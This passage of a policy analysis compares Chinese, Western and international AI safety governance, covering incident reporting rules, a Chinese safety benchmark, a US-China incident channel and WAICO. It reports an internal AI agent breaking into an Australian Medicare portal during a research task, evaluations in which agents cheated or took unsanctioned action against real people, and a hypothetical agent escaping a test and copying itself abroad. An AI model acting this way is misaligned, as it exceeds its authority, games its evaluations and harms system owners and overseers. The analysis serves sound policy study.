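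It is less settled who would act in an emergency. In October 2026 the British government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that its National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. It was also considering how to identify and report near misses. American officials want to add AI to existing incident response plans, as Raunak and Cihon explain in *AI Incident Management* (2026). The June 2026 presidential order also provided for a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

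China's plans for emergency drills and vulnerability tracking come from TC260, a cybersecurity committee. Like the other two governments, China is extending systems built to handle hackers and software flaws to cover AI, which works best when an AI incident looks like a cyberattack.

### The Medicare breach as a test

One recent incident did look like a cyberattack. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, which had been assigned to research medical spending, retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

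OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

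Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and nine inside the Australian government. Every deadline in the table starts when somebody discovers or identifies an incident, so none would have shortened the first delay.

California's SB 53 probably required no report, because nobody died or was injured and the harm was far from catastrophic. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that it did. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on 15 August, but the Act was not yet in force. Either report would have gone to an American state, which would have had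 no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline might have been 17 August. But the code probably did not apply, because the agent was internal, the victim was outside Europe and the damage was limited. The report would again have gone to the AI Office, not the Australian government.

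If the portal had been in China, the country's incident rules would have put the duty to report mainly on the agency running it. A breach involving no personal records might have been too minor to require a report. If a report was required, the agency would have had hours to alert the authorities, so the rules could have removed most of the nine-day delay within government. They would have done little about OpenAI's silence, because the agency couldn't have reported a breach it didn't know about.

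Point 10's mechanism for sharing threat information, if it worked, would suit this case better than the American laws do. The agent had found a weakness in a government system that other people could also have exploited, and the owner needed to know about it even though nobody was hurt. The traceability that Point 10 proposes might also have helped the agency identify the intruder, if it noticed the intrusion. But Point 10 doesn't say that a company in one country must warn a government in another, or how quickly, so OpenAI could have waited until September without breaching it.

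None of these texts clearly required OpenAI to tell the owner of the portal. A simple duty to warn the victim promptly, whatever the size of the harm, would have been more useful to Australia than any of them. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could include such a duty.

### Severe risks and the rest of *anquan*

The official mandates of Western institutes mostly concentrate on severe risks from frontier models, as people often say. CAISI's list of weapons and cyber risks is short, and Kyle explicitly left bias and free speech to other teams. By contrast, China's approach is often said to cover everything that *anquan* can mean, and TC260's Framework extends to lost jobs and energy use.

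The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets two specialist bodies against a whole country's policy. Western governments also worry about discrimination, privacy and harmful content, but they assign them to other departments and regulators. The institutes don't keep strictly to their mandates either. The British institute has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, on child sexual abuse imagery and on AI's effect on productivity at work. CAISI looks for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and that term could easily cover political content.

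Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from China's Fudan University, instead interprets the new names as a move away from setting guardrails and towards technical standards and international competition. This interpretation fits CAISI, whose mandate includes competition with other countries, but fits the British institute poorly, since it still researches how to keep AI systems under human control and has funded 60 projects on making them behave as intended.

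The two sides overlap mainly in the severe risks they now worry about, which are AI that helps with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Both have also noticed that AI systems can misbehave during tests. The British institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Version 3.0 of the TC260 Framework warned of similar behaviour two months after the cheating report. Chinese and British testers could usefully share findings on this problem even if they disagree on other issues.

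The Chinese and Western approaches still differ most on political content. Before a Chinese company can launch a chatbot, it has to deal with the question of whether the model criticizes the government, which a British tester has no reason to check.

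## Has any of it been put into practice, and how seriously should it be taken?

Most of what Point 10 calls for already exists or is being built within China, and much of it predates the Action Plan. Hardly any of it seems to be operating between countries. The closest thing is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States proposed and the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026.

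### A benchmark for testing

In July 2026 a research centre led by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) started work on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. The centre was still recruiting companies and experts to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre argued that current frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance and that industry needs a standard testing platform. The Action Plan had called for a testing system a year earlier, so this argument was close to an official admission that China lacked an adequate one.

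The benchmark will have six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Within these, the centre wants to cover 31 specific risks. Testers will use stress tests, human oversight and fuzzing, which means feeding a model many odd inputs to see where it fails. They will look for invented facts, data leaks and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

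All of this is worth measuring, but it looks like a test for ordinary commercial products. None of the six dimensions is plainly about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though some of the 31 risks may be. Jailbreak tests are of limited help because they measure how easily someone can talk a model into helping with a dangerous request, but not how useful that help would be. The British and American institutes spend much of their effort on measuring how useful it would be.

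### More plans, and a promise of law

The 2026 World AI Conference produced two more action plans on 17 July. MIIT guided the one on AI ethics, which asks countries to adopt "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Point 10 of the 2025 plan uses nearly the same wording. The new plan asks countries to act in light of their national conditions, so each can set its own tiers. A year after the 2025 plan called for tiers and a shared framework, the main result was another plan urging countries to act.

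The ethics plan improves on Point 10 in one respect, because MIIT has taken responsibility for working with international organizations to carry it out. The ministry also wants to encourage the open release of tools for explainability, privacy protection and reducing bias. This gives some direction to Point 10's general call for more research, though Xinhua mentioned no budget.

The other is the National Development and Reform Commission's cooperation plan, which is mostly about development. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists areas including data, computing power, open-source software, applications and training. It mentions safety mainly as a quality the open-source ecosystem should have.

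The Commission made a more important promise on 3 November 2026, when it said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A law could bind the companies that build the most capable models, which none of the action plans can do, and could assign a regulator to test those models for severe risks. Until there is a text, nobody can tell whether it will do either.

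China's domestic standards already go further than Point 10. But they are weak evidence that the Action Plan changed anything, because TC260 had started work on them at least six months before the plan came out.

### The incident channel with the United States

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out the contentious subject of chip export controls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue around the same time. Within a week of Bessent's proposal, they had agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to talk again in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*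 (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

This agreement is the closest match so far to Point 10's provisions on sharing threat information and responding to emergencies. China accepted it quickly, which suggests the Action Plan's wording was not only for show. But the agreement was limited. On 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

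*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also raised roughly the details missing from Point 10. It argued that China and the United States first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report one.

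Another difficulty is that the channel connects governments, but companies usually learn of incidents first. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and copied itself to a rented server abroad without damaging anything, the company might have no duty to tell Beijing, and without a report Beijing couldn't warn Washington. In the US, a report under California's law would go to the state, not to the federal officials who would presumably use the channel.

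Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen the following week, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement is welcome, but Point 10 doesn't cover military decisions, and the agreement leaves all the questions about the channel open.

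By early December there was no clear public evidence that the November round of the dialogue had taken place or that the channel was working, though officials may have kept quiet about both. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column published on 24 November in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) still treated the dialogue as something the two countries had agreed to hold. He suggested that it next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

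Even a working channel would serve only two countries. No wider arrangement for sharing AI threat information that includes China has come to light, nor has any for mutual recognition of safety assessments. Yao acknowledges that countries don't recognize each other's AI rules and standards, which raises costs for companies. The Fudan review repeats a forecast by the market research firm IDC that about 70 percent of multinational companies will have to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions by 2028. The exact figure is guesswork, but the predicted move toward separate systems is the opposite of what the Action Plan proposed.

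### WAICO has members but isn't yet in force

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The Chinese government now counts 38 founding members. None is a Western country or a close Western ally, according to the magazine India's World.

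WAICO probably isn't legally established yet, though Chinese officials speak of it as if it were. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and in November China became the first of the 38 to approve it (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). China's foreign ministry said at the time that it was still working to make the organization operational, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

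Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes but has little place in its functions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. Members commit to addressing AI risks together and promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The organization's functions include matching supply with demand, building capacity, aligning technical standards, sharing best practices and supporting open-source software, but not testing models or handling incidents. It may deal only with civilian AI.

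The functions on standards and best practices could still help with Point 10. A body that aligns its members' technical standards could later help them recognize each other's test results. It could also adopt a safety framework. If efforts at consensus fail, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 countries join, a meeting of 26 could adopt a framework with 18 votes. China might then describe the framework as widely recognized even though no Western country had taken part.

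Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement and also belongs to the international network of safety institutes, which China has not joined. Kenyan officials could therefore share testing methods between the two groups.

### The UN bodies

The Action Plan also supported two UN bodies, and both now exist. China's plan deserves little of the credit, because governments had already agreed on the idea in 2024. The General Assembly settled the bodies' terms of reference in August 2025, a month after the Shanghai conference. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence for governments, which discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Yao reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings, with more detailed assessments to follow.

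Neither body appears to have produced a common test, a risk threshold or a procedure for emergencies. Magliveras dismisses the whole process, saying it cannot lead to binding regulation. That is a little harsh on a scientific panel in its first year, since governments are unlikely to agree on rules for a risk while they disagree about its size. But for now the UN offers little more than a place to discuss AI safety.

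### Who is the audience?

Sceptics see the Action Plan mainly as diplomacy. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by India's World, argues that Beijing wants to show leadership while Washington withdraws from setting international norms. He also argues that Beijing hopes developing countries will accept its state-centred vision for governing technology.

Chinese sources support much of this. Xi presented WAICO as a way to "answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, describes the country's record. It lists documents on safety, but for development it reports promises of 5,000 AI training places over five years, a weather warning system for 30 countries, and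 AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League.

This shows where China has so far been willing to make specific promises to other countries. It doesn't prove that the safety language is insincere. A government can want influence in Africa and also worry about dangerous AI, and people who have had some training may be better able to regulate it.

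The best evidence on the other side concerns the TC260 Framework. Sheehan and Singer concluded that its second version was written mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it more likely to reflect what Chinese officials really think and to lead to rules. They found some signs of a foreign audience, since TC260 published an official English translation and described the first version as a way to promote consensus among governments. But the committee released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China launched a rather vague initiative on spreading AI through the economy. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese standards.

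The same test gives the opposite answer for the Action Plan. China launched the plan at an international conference, published it in English the same day and sent it to the UN within the week. So the two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different documents. Since July 2025, China has introduced new standards at home but mostly made further appeals abroad, which fits that reading.

The criticism that holds up best is that China has written standards quickly without giving enough attention to the worst risks. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier AI risks was behind that of the United States, and that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Version 3.0 of the Framework has since strengthened the rhetoric on severe risks considerably, but the practice has changed less, at least in public,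 and the July benchmark doesn't obviously close the gap.

### Did the West retreat first?

Chinese scholars reply that Western governments are the ones losing interest in safety. Yao cites the renaming of the British and American institutes, the shift from safety towards innovation and investment at the 2025 AI summit in Paris and the 2026 summit in India, and a similar shift in a G7 statement of June 2025.

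The summits are better evidence than the names, but the claim has become less convincing since the review came out in July 2026. The EU began to enforce its rules for the most capable models in August, and the one cross-border safety arrangement that China has agreed to was Bessent's idea. Trump's speech in Shenzhen fits the claim, but American policy is clearly more mixed than the speech.

A Western retreat wouldn't improve China's own testing, though it would weaken the suggestion that putting development first is peculiar to China. The Fudan review says that development has become the central theme of national AI policies and that security has lost some emphasis, and it discusses China's policies under that heading too.

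*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, is the strongest recent sign that some people in the Chinese system take extreme risks seriously. It warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

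Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, so the essay probably wasn't meant only for foreign governments. But it doesn't require any ministry to act, and Chinese officials had been warning about loss of control for some time before it appeared. The promised legislation will be a better guide to how seriously China takes the risk, particularly if it requires someone outside the companies to test for the behaviour the essay describes and allows a regulator to stop a release when the results are bad.
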